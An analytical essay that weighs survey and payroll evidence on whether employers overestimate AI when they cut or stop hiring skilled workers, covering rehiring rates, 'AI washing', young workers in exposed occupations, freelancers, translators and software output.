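| Gartner | Forecast, September 2026 | Employers will need to rehire 30% of the employees AI replaced by 2029 |

Visier's figure is the most trustworthy for what it measures because it does not rely on anyone's memory or opinion, but it covers all layoffs, whatever their cause. According to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*, the data run from 2018 to 2024 and include only people who returned within 15 months. By Challenger's count, more than nine-tenths of AI-attributed cuts since 2023 came after 2024, too late to be in Visier's data.

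The 5.3 per cent is therefore more useful as a baseline. Employers were already rehiring about one in 20 of the people they laid off before many employers blamed AI, and Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* reports that the rate has been fairly stable since 2018, with a recent uptick. Some reversals of AI-attributed layoffs would have happened anyway. However, Visier's figure excludes every case in which an employer hires someone new for the old job.

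In these records, employers rehired high performers at 2.2 times the rate of other staff, and managers and people with 10 to 15 years' service also came back more often than average. This fits the idea that employers overlook what experienced people do. But the average rehire rate was only 5.3 per cent, so the rate for high performers can't have been above about 12 per cent.

### Why the estimates differ

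Much of the disagreement arises because some figures count employers and others count employees. Orgvue and Robert Half count employers, so one that dismissed 100 people and rehired one can report that it has rehired staff. Suppose that 32 per cent of employers reverse some of their cuts, and each restores 15 per cent of the jobs it cut. If all the employers are the same size, only 4.8 per cent of the jobs come back, which is close to Visier's figure. Gartner's forecast of 50 per cent also counts companies, while its forecast of 30 per cent counts employees, so the second is not necessarily a downward revision of the first. In June, Gartner worded the forecast for employees as "up to 30%", which would be correct even if the share were 5 per cent.

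The Careerminds poll can't be reconciled with Visier's records in this way. Its answers imply that companies refilled between 26 and 60 per cent of the roles they cut, if their cuts were similar in size. Part of the difference may be real, because Careerminds asked about AI layoffs and counted roles instead of people. But the respondents are unusual. More than three-quarters said their organisation had laid off staff because of technology such as AI, in a period when AI accounted for a small share of announced cuts. About 2 per cent said their company had waited more than a year to rehire, although Careerminds had chosen people who made layoffs within the past year. Those respondents may have been thinking of earlier layoffs, or answering carelessly.

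SHL's result is implausible if taken literally. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19 per cent would mean that employers replaced about 30 million people with AI and then asked them back. That is more than a full year of US layoffs and discharges at the March 2026 rate. Some respondents may have blamed AI for an ordinary layoff, and others may have misread the question or hurried through an online form. SHL also surveyed only employed people and counted an invitation to return as a return.

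Fortune misreported SHL's 19 per cent figure. The headline of *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) states that nearly 20 per cent of US workers replaced by AI "are being asked back", but SHL's figure is a share of all the American workers it polled, most of whom presumably still had their old jobs. The share asked back must have been higher among workers who said AI had replaced them.

Some sources also present forecasts of reversed layoffs as findings. Forrester expects employers to undo half of the layoffs they blame on AI, by hiring abroad or for less pay, but its public summary does not explain how it arrived at that figure. A later Forrester press release, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, states that the predictions "reveal" that employers will reverse over half. TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* puts the forecast in the present tense and adds that the same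 people are coming back, which Forrester did not predict. An employer that moves a job to a cheaper country may not have lost money, even if AI never did the work.

### Regret and cost

The polls on regret have similar problems. Careerminds asked personnel managers whether they would handle their AI layoffs differently. About 41 per cent said they definitely would, 50 per cent would make selective changes, such as cutting different roles, and 8.4 per cent would change nothing. CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* (2026) counts the first two groups as regretting the layoffs, which would include a manager who would cut 90 of the same 100 jobs again.

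When Careerminds asked managers how the replacement had gone, 21 per cent said that AI had fully replaced the roles without problems, 66 per cent that it had replaced some of them, and 12 per cent that the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. These answers suggest that many employers expected somewhat too much of AI but were not completely wrong. Fifty-five per cent said the technology needed more human oversight than they had expected, which supports the view that employers underestimate how much work it takes to check AI's output. However, the managers were looking back on decisions whose results they already knew.

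Careerminds claims in a heading of its report that 75 per cent of organisations found that AI layoffs cost more than they saved. But in its data, 31 per cent lost money after rehiring, 42 per cent broke even and 27 per cent came out ahead.

Visier's "$19M mistake" is also small relative to the number of layoffs. The company assumes that finance firms laid off 83,000 people in 2024, rehired about 6,000 and paid each rehire a 3 per cent premium on a $100,000 salary. That comes to about $230 per person laid off. The estimate leaves out severance pay and lost work, which could cost far more, but the premium alone would give a manager little reason to regret the layoffs.

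All of these companies sell something to employers that worry about handling layoffs badly, and Robert Half earns money when those employers hire again, so they have a reason to publicise high numbers. That doesn't make the answers false, and Visier published the lowest estimate despite having the same interest. How a sponsor counted reversals predicts the size of its estimate better than what it sells does.

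### Gartner's survey of returns

In the third quarter of 2025, Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenues of at least $1 billion that were testing or using AI agents or other automation. About 80 per cent reported workforce reductions. Gartner reports that companies with high returns on the technology had cut staff about as often as those with modest or negative returns. Its analyst Helen Poitevin concluded that cutting staff may free up money in the budget but doesn't produce returns.

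The survey doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Suppose that AI works well at half of these companies and disappoints at the other half, and that 80 per cent of each group cut staff, the first group because of AI and the second because sales are weak. Both groups would have cut staff equally often, even though AI did replace people in the first. Weak companies might also have had lower returns without the cuts.

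The comparison also has little statistical power, because only about 70 of the 350 companies had made no cuts. In *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026), Poitevin says the layoffs seemed to be a one-time exercise "by many in small amounts". If a company dismisses 1 per cent of its staff, the effect on its returns would be hardly noticeable, whether AI did their work well or badly.

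The result is evidence against the idea that companies cut staff mainly where AI has been shown to work, because companies that used it successfully would then have cut more often. It also shows why the 80 per cent figure does not measure replacement by AI. In October 2025, Gartner asked 321 heads of customer service whether they had reduced staff because of AI, and only 20 per cent said yes.

Layoffs could also reduce the benefits of AI by frightening the people who remain. In Fortune, Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, describes an analysis of millions of employee reviews. Employees' comments about AI became much more negative after their company announced AI layoffs, and companies with more negative comments tended to be less productive. Ma thinks resentful staff use AI less well. The link may also exist because staff at struggling companies have more to complain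 about.

### Why companies name AI

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some companies were "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but that AI was also displacing some workers. In Orgvue's poll, 69 per cent of personnel managers said that employers use AI to justify broader changes. They named economic conditions (43 per cent) and restructuring (31 per cent) as the main causes of job cuts. Gartner estimates that only 1 per cent of layoffs in the first half of 2025 happened because AI had made employees more productive.

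Executives may also want to show investors that their spending on AI is paying off. Poitevin says that many chief executives use layoffs to demonstrate quick returns. According to SmarterArticles, another Gartner analyst, Tori Paulman, said that more than half of the firm's large clients had received a target for savings from AI. A department head who is given such a target may cut jobs and credit AI without believing that it can do the work.

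If executives attribute layoffs to AI to raise the share price, it usually doesn't work. Ma and his colleagues studied hundreds of American public companies' announcements of AI investments and layoffs over five years. On average, share prices barely moved when a company announced AI layoffs, and in more than half of cases the reaction was negative or close to zero. Block, whose shares jumped, was an exception.

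That does not rule out the motive, because executives can still hope for the reaction Block got. The average also doesn't show whether naming AI helped. If a company's shares would have fallen 2 per cent after an unexplained layoff but instead didn't move, the explanation was worth 2 per cent. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare similar layoffs with and without the mention of AI.

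Some companies dismiss people to pay for AI. Angelo reports that Microsoft and Meta have said they needed to cut staff to free up cash while they spend heavily on data centres, and Ma found companies that began layoffs before they invested. Lichtenberg reports that Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts the layoffs, said in April that the money for people's jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was doing their work. If these layoffs are a mistake, the companies have misjudged the profits from AI, not its ability to do the work of the people they dismissed.

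### Cutting before the AI is ready

Layoffs made in anticipation of better AI are more relevant to whether managers overestimate it. Davenport and Srinivasan found such layoffs in their survey of executives, and Gartner lists them among its main workplace trends for 2026. Briefly's *AI layoffs to backfire* quotes Forrester's complaint that too often "the C-suite lays workers off for the future promise of AI". In Orgvue's poll, 23 per cent of the organisations that had made layoffs relied on broad assumptions about AI instead of a detailed analysis of the roles.

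Even a correct forecast is a poor reason to dismiss people early. Suppose a team costs $1 million a year and does work worth $1.3 million, and its manager correctly expects that AI will be able to do the same work for $200,000 a year from January 2028. Dismissing the team in January 2027 would save $1 million that year but lose $1.3 million of work, leaving the company $300,000 worse off than if it had waited.

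Laying off a team before AI can do its work makes sense if that work is worth less than the team's pay, but then the company should make the cut with or without AI. It may also make sense if the company urgently needs cash. Otherwise, an executive who cuts early probably expects AI to be ready sooner than it will be, or undervalues the team's work in the meantime. Leaving vacancies unfilled is a cheaper way to act on the same forecast, because the company can resume hiring if AI takes longer than expected.

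### Telling a mistaken belief from a convenient statement

What happens to the work after a layoff can help to show why the company made it:

| Real reason for the layoff | Who does the work afterwards | Rehiring for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work | AI | Rare |
| The manager wrongly believed that AI could do it | Remaining staff, or nobody | Likely, once problems appear |
| An ordinary cut that the company blames on AI | Nobody if demand has fallen, otherwise remaining or cheaper staff | Depends on demand |
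| The company needs money for AI | Remaining staff, or nobody | Depends on the budget |

The rate of reversal alone does not show whether managers overestimated AI. A company that dismissed people it no longer needed has no reason to rehire them, even if AI cannot do their work, and a company that restores roles may do so for reasons other than AI's failings. In a July poll of American hiring managers by Robert Half, 32 per cent of those whose organisations had cut roles because of AI said they later had to restore the same or similar ones. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), 40 per cent of this group cited a lack of knowledge specific to the organisation, and 38 per cent said the work needed more human checking than expected. Both reasons suggest that managers had misjudged AI or the job. But 39 per cent cited growing demand, which could have required more staff even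 if the AI did everything they expected.

What a company did before a layoff is the best evidence of whether its managers sincerely believed that AI could do the work. Managers who believe this have usually tested the AI, know which tasks it will take over and have budgeted for it. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast similarly consider a plan credible only if it names the work that AI changes. Managers who meet this standard can still be wrong, for instance because they tested the AI on easy cases.

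Comparing what a company tells different audiences also helps. If a firm credits AI in a call with investors but doesn't tick the automation box on New York's layoff form, it has given at least one of them an incomplete account. Job advertisements are stronger evidence. An insurer that dismisses 100 claims handlers, citing AI, and advertises 60 similar posts abroad in the same month never expected AI to do all their work. It probably did expect that if it instead advertises the posts a year later, after complaints have doubled.

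## Employment and pay in the professions most exposed to AI

Payroll records and household surveys reflect jobs that employers leave unfilled, which layoff announcements miss. If employers were replacing experts with AI on a large scale, employment or pay should have fallen in the occupations where AI can do most of the work. So far, researchers have found declines mainly among the youngest workers and freelancers, and they disagree about how much AI contributed to them.

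### Measuring exposure and its effects

Researchers build an exposure index by having people or an AI model rate the tasks in each occupation. In the best-known index, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an accountant has ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0. The accountant's exposure is (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.6.

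Anthropic's index also draws on what people do with its AI, Claude. A task counts only if the older index rates it as feasible and enough people use Claude for it at work. It counts in full if Claude does it alone and half if Claude assists a person. If people used Claude for only three of the accountant's tasks and it did one of them alone, the exposure would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.2. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) points out that the two indices are not independent, so a result that holds with both is less well confirmed than it seems.

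Researchers then compare more and less exposed jobs before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Meng and Chen also compare age groups. Using official records from 21 American states, they measured how employment changed between the year before ChatGPT and the end of 2025:

| Age | Most exposed fifth of industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 24 | −13% | +9% |
| 35 to 44 | +2% | +7% (implied by their other results) |

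Exposed industries lost about 20 per cent relative to the others among young workers and about 5 per cent among older workers, a difference of about 16 per cent. This figure excludes anything that affected all young workers equally, or all workers in exposed industries equally, but it still includes any change that hit young people in exposed industries especially hard, whether or not AI caused it.

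### Two earlier predictions

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation. Machine-learning researchers judged whether 70 occupations could be automated, and an algorithm extended their judgements to 702. Frey and Osborne estimated only what might become technically possible, perhaps within "a decade or two", but many readers took the figure as a forecast of unemployment.

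The 47 per cent estimate would have been badly wrong as a forecast of job losses, because American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. The ranking of occupations has also held up poorly. It gave accountants and auditors a 94 per cent chance of automation, but their number grew over the next decade. It put the chance at about 4 per cent for writers and software developers, who now rank high on indices of exposure to language models. Part of the problem was that the method treated each occupation as either entirely automatable or not automatable at all. In 2016 the economist Melanie Arntz and her colleagues accounted for differences in tasks within occupations and estimated that only 9 per cent of jobs in rich countries were at high risk.

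Bank tellers are the usual example of a job that survived automation, although their work is less expert. The economist James Bessen found that after cash machines spread, the number of tellers needed in the average urban branch in the United States fell from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and looser regulation made it easier to open them, so the number of urban branches grew by 43 per cent. These figures imply that the new branches made up for most of the loss, leaving about 7 per cent fewer tellers in urban branches overall. Across the country, the number of tellers rose slightly, from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010.

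The number of bank tellers then fell to about 350,000 by 2023, as customers began to bank on their phones and banks closed branches. Cash machines had taken over one of the teller's tasks, while phones removed much of the reason to visit a branch. A bank manager who predicted in 1980 that machines would soon replace tellers would have been wrong for 30 years, but within a few years of 2010 tellers were no longer evidence that automation doesn't reduce employment.

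### Young workers in the United States

The most influential study of generative AI and employment, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six American workers. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6 per cent between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew by 6 to 9 per cent.

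The gap has since widened. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an update with data to June 2026, reports that young people's employment was down about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and up about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15 per cent a year earlier.

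Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to support their own work. Base pay has changed little so far, though the figures exclude bonuses and shares.

These results do little to support the idea that employers are already replacing experts. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employment rose for experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice, and fell for young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures. This fits the theory that language models are best at what people have already written down.

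The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and part of it opened before AI was in wide use. It is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Their strongest evidence in the 2025 version came from comparing workers within the same firm, which rules out the explanation that exposed young people simply worked for firms in trouble. That comparison showed a relative decline of 16 per cent. The update still shows a decline, but the result depends more on the details of the method.

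Meng and Chen had a similar problem with the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. In national totals up to September 2026, the gap between young and older workers was about 12 per cent. When they weighted every combination of occupation, state and month equally, the gap shrank to 2 per cent, which could easily be chance. Equal weights let a rare occupation in a small state count as much as software developers in California, so the national totals are a better guide to how many jobs are missing. But an effect that appeared everywhere AI can do the work should still have shown up with equal weights.

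### Other explanations for the gap

Young people in these industries have fallen behind before. Meng and Chen applied the same classification of industries to the downturns of 2001 and 2008–09 and found gaps of about 15 and 18 per cent, close to the recent 16 per cent. Language models can't have caused the earlier gaps. Employers in a downturn often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, which hurts the young most. Unlike in those downturns, however, employment of older workers in exposed industries did not fall in the recent period, and the gap is unusually large for a period without a recession.

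Remote work is a more specific alternative explanation. Jobs that people can do on a computer at home are often jobs that AI can help with. In the advertisements that *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) analyses, senior jobs offered as remote had an average exposure to AI of 0.665, compared with 0.580 for those that were neither remote nor hybrid. The remote share of senior advertisements fell from 15.2 to 13.0 per cent after ChatGPT's release. An employer that calls its staff back to the office will therefore seem to be cutting exposed jobs, even if it has never used AI. Employers may also hesitate to hire beginners for remote jobs, because they are harder to train remotely.

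Rost and Stephany report that Lambert and Schindler (2026) found a weaker link between AI exposure and the fall in junior hiring after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also account for remote work and still find a gap. Both results can be right if remote work explains part of the decline. Jobs exposed to AI and jobs that can be done remotely overlap so much that it may be impossible to say how large that part is.

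Rost and Stephany also cite studies that make the evidence less clear. Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. Employment in exposed jobs could still have fallen, because a graduate who works in a café or stays at university is not unemployed. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues (2026) found that employment of 20- to 29-year-olds was lower in more exposed jobs, but the difference was not statistically significant after they accounted for remote work and the recession, which they consider the main cause.

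Ando and colleagues (2026) studied online vacancies in 110 economies and found that, after ChatGPT's release, vacancies fell in more exposed occupations relative to others, but not significantly more for junior than for senior jobs. Curierul Național's *La patru ani de la lansarea ChatGPT, locurile de muncă vacante* (2026) reports that French vacancies in the most exposed occupations are 20 to 35 per cent below the expected level, including for jobs that require several years' experience, according to an index by the credit insurer Coface.

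If senior vacancies are falling too, AI may be affecting experts more than it appears from the American payroll data. Employment and vacancies can diverge for years, because an employer can stop advertising senior jobs while keeping its senior staff. But the fall could also come from fewer experienced people changing jobs, which would reduce vacancies without any loss of work.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the decline started too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where Brynjolfsson's team works, acknowledges that falls in early-career hiring in official US records may also predate ChatGPT. It also cites Johnston and Makridis (2026), who found that employment rose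 in more exposed sectors up to 2024. But an early start can't explain why the gap kept widening in 2025 and 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. AI may well have added to a decline that began for other reasons.

### What happened at employers that use AI

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether an employer uses it. The Danish study *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares employers directly. It links a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, lawyers, journalists and software developers.

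Humlum and Vestergaard found that two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had changed average earnings and hours by less than 2 per cent in either direction. This was true even of workers who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. Workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9 per cent more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but the encouraged workers had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. The difference disappeared when Humlum and Vestergaard compared how each group's earnings had changed since November 2022.

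Among users, 85 per cent said they spent the saved time on other tasks in their job, and some had new tasks, such as checking AI's output. By the end of 2024, the saved time had not led to fewer posts. The records stop there, before AI agents could do long assignments, so they are weak evidence about 2026. However, the Danish study by Bonin and colleagues, which runs to late 2025, found lower employment at small firms that adopted AI early.

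Denmark had the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations as the United States, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce employment of young people more than other workplaces did. This suggests that something other than AI caused the decline, although Humlum and Vestergaard note that their method would miss an effect if firms changed their hiring in anticipation of AI rather than when they adopted it. If managers everywhere stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, employment would fall equally at firms with and without chatbots. Researchers couldn't tell this apart from an ordinary slowdown from the Danish data.

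American evidence on firms that adopt AI is mixed. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted generative AI, but they inferred adoption from job advertisements that mention AI skills, a method that may miss firms that simply buy chatbots for their staff. According to Meng and Chen, Baird and colleagues found that firms using Copilot, an AI coding tool, hired more entry-level software engineers.

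Menaka Hampole and three other economists studied a longer period, from 2010 to 2023, when most workplace AI was older machine learning. They found that firms wanted fewer people in occupations whose tasks were, on average, more exposed to AI. For the same average exposure, demand fell less when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. For example, AI might halve the time for every task in one analyst's job and take over half of the tasks in another's. Both jobs have the same average exposure, but the second analyst can move to the tasks that AI doesn't do. Firms that used AI also grew, which offset most of the lost demand, so the effect on total employment was small.

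### Freelancers

A client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't post the next project, so substitution should appear on freelance platforms before it appears on payrolls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. In a later study of 1.4 million advertisements up to July 2023, demand for writing fell by about 30 per cent. Demand for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17 per cent after AI image generators appeared, The Decoder reports.

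The decline in freelance postings has continued. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) cites the data firm Vollna, which counted more than 2.2 million projects posted in 2025 on Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms. Postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including writing (32 per cent), IT and networking (27 per cent) and translation (20 per cent). In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3 per cent and the whole market by 19.1 per cent. Upwork told investors that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less.

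AI can't have caused all of this. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that Upwork is getting fewer new clients because of changes to Google's search engine. That would reduce postings in every category, so the difference between categories is better evidence of AI's effect than the total. Entry-level projects fell about 13 per cent relative to the market (0.707 ÷ 0.809 = 0.87).

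Some freelance work has grown. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a report written with Upwork in November 2026, finds that demand has shifted between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. OpenAI sells AI and Upwork sells access to freelancers, so both benefit from the message that AI creates work for people. Upwork's own figures, as reported by Huxiu, show that in early 2026 the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production was up 90 per cent in a year, but the average contract paid 13 per cent less. Together, these figures imply that total spending on such contracts grew by about 65 per cent.

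Independent researchers Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7 per cent in the categories most exposed to AI. Education, work history and ratings together became about 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients also moved towards cheaper freelancers. These findings fit Autor and Thompson's theory of what happens when AI lets more people do the part of a job that few could do before.

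Experienced programmers had done better by mid-2025. Freelancers with at least a quarter of their work in coding earned 11 per cent more for the same jobs than in November 2022, according to Upwork data in Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). Consumer prices rose by about 8 per cent over the same period, so the real gain was small.

### Translators and writers

Translation is probably the profession where forecasts of decline have been most accurate. Machine translation was already useful years before ChatGPT. Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets and found that employment of translators grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that without this effect, the country would have had about 28,000 more translation jobs by 2023. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British union for writers,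 36 per cent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, though people who had lost work may have been more likely to answer.

Freelance postings for writing and translation were still declining more than two years after the first sharp falls. If clients had overestimated AI, some should have gone back to hiring freelancers after seeing the results, since they can do so in minutes and without admitting a mistake to a board or a union. The continued decline is some of the best evidence that AI can replace skilled work and that customers are satisfied enough not to return.

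The fall in jobs is weaker evidence that AI's work is as good as experts' work. A company that buys a translation into Japanese often can't read Japanese, so it may not notice if the text is clumsy or wrong. Some clients do notice problems. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) reports an 87 per cent rise in advertisements for people to clean up AI's output. The percentage is hard to interpret without the number of advertisements, since an increase from 1,000 to 1,870 would be trivial beside the fall in writing jobs. Freelancers also complained that clients offered too little for this work, which suggests that some clients still underestimate how long it takes to correct a bad draft.

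### Coding activity and software releases

Software is the profession with the best records of what people produce, but a manager using them could easily count the wrong thing. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. According to an article from MIT's business school, downloads did not rise to match.

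Work such as code review probably limits how much programmers can release, as it did at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. Programmers may also write more code than a project needs because writing it now takes so little effort.

Suppose a company has 100 programmers, and activity per person rises by 180 per cent but releases per person rise by only 30 per cent. The company would need 77 programmers to keep up its old pace of releases (100 ÷ 1.3). A manager who looked only at activity might conclude that 36 were enough (100 ÷ 2.8), but they would produce 47 per cent as many releases as before. The company could need more than 77 if the software becomes harder to maintain, or fewer if it never needed all those releases.

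The same mistake is possible wherever a computer records an expert's activity. A law firm could make it by counting drafts instead of settled cases, and a hospital by counting reports instead of correct diagnoses. It would be safer to choose the measure before introducing AI and to pick one that clients or patients would notice.

Releases are also an imperfect measure, because a release can contain one small correction or a year's work, and new software takes time to find users. If programmers put their extra effort into better releases rather than more, the 30 per cent figure understates the benefit. But the benefit would have to be far larger than 30 per cent to justify keeping only 36 of the 100 programmers.

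### What overestimation would look like in employment data

No study appears to have found employment data in which exposed occupations shrink and then recover, as they should if many managers had overestimated AI, cut too deeply and then discovered the mistake. Pay might also rise in that case, as employers competed to hire back the people they needed. In the United States, the employment gap between exposed and less exposed young workers widened rather than narrowed, from 15 to 19 per cent in about a year.

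A persistent gap doesn't prove that the managers were right. AI has improved so fast that some mistaken beliefs about it may have become true before anyone had to reverse a decision. Suppose a manager stopped hiring junior analysts in January 2024, believing that AI could do their work, but AI couldn't do it until January 2026. The manager was wrong for two years and the remaining staff had to cover the work, but employment records would show only a lasting fall in employment.

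Hiring freezes also leave less evidence than layoffs. An employer that dismisses 50 people and rehires 30 of them has visibly reversed its decision, while one that leaves 50 vacancies open for a year and then fills 30 appears to have had a slow year for hiring. If some managers overestimate AI and others underestimate it, their errors partly cancel out in national totals.

Even a clear recovery in young people's employment would be hard to interpret, because it also recovers after ordinary downturns. Researchers would have to check whether it recovered more at firms whose managers had expected AI to take over the work than at similar firms whose managers had expected less of AI.

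### Where the next experts will come from

Fewer junior hires could lead to a shortage of experts later, even if AI does everything juniors used to do. This is because people in most professions learn from routine work, as radiologists do from easy scans. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether people can gain judgement without this "grunt work" and calls the problem a Catch-22 of experience.

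*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) models how this could happen. Workers in the model learn by doing tasks that demand more skill than they have. For example, on a skill scale from 0 to 10, a worker at level 4 who takes on a level 6 task does it badly at first but improves. If AI simplifies the task to level 4, the worker does it well at once and learns nothing from it.

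In Althoff and Reichardt's middle scenario for AI progress, average skill falls for this reason, and verbal skills lose the most value. But average wages rise by 28 per cent because AI makes people more productive. The gap between high and low earners narrows because less skilled workers can do jobs that used to be closed to them. When the model includes the cost of learning to use AI, the average wage gain falls to 0.3 per cent. Because this one assumption changes the results so much, the model is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for forecasting the size of its effects.

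A shortage of experienced people would develop slowly. A hypothetical profession where people work for 40 years and employers hire 1,000 beginners a year has 40,000 members, 30,000 of them with at least ten years' experience. If employers cut hiring by 19 per cent, the profession has 950 fewer people after five years, but just as many experienced ones. That number starts to fall only after ten years, and by year 20 it is down by 1,900, or about 6 per cent. If employers then restore hiring, the first additional beginners will have ten years' experience in year 30.

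Whether this becomes a shortage depends on how much experienced labour employers still want. If AI reduces the need for experts by more than 6 per cent over those 20 years, there will be enough of them. An employer that cuts junior hiring is therefore relying on a prediction of what AI will do a decade or more from now, which is much harder to judge than what it can do today. The employer won't bear all the consequences if it is wrong, because it can try to hire experts whom its competitors trained. If every employer relies on this, too few will train anyone.

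AI could also help people become experts faster. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, especially to IT support and office work, which don't require formal qualifications. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. The researchers found no such effect for teachers or accountants, who need years of education before they can start. The link may exist only because chatbots appeal to people who are new to a job. Two years of data are also too little to tell whether these newcomers will develop the judgement of people who learned without AI.
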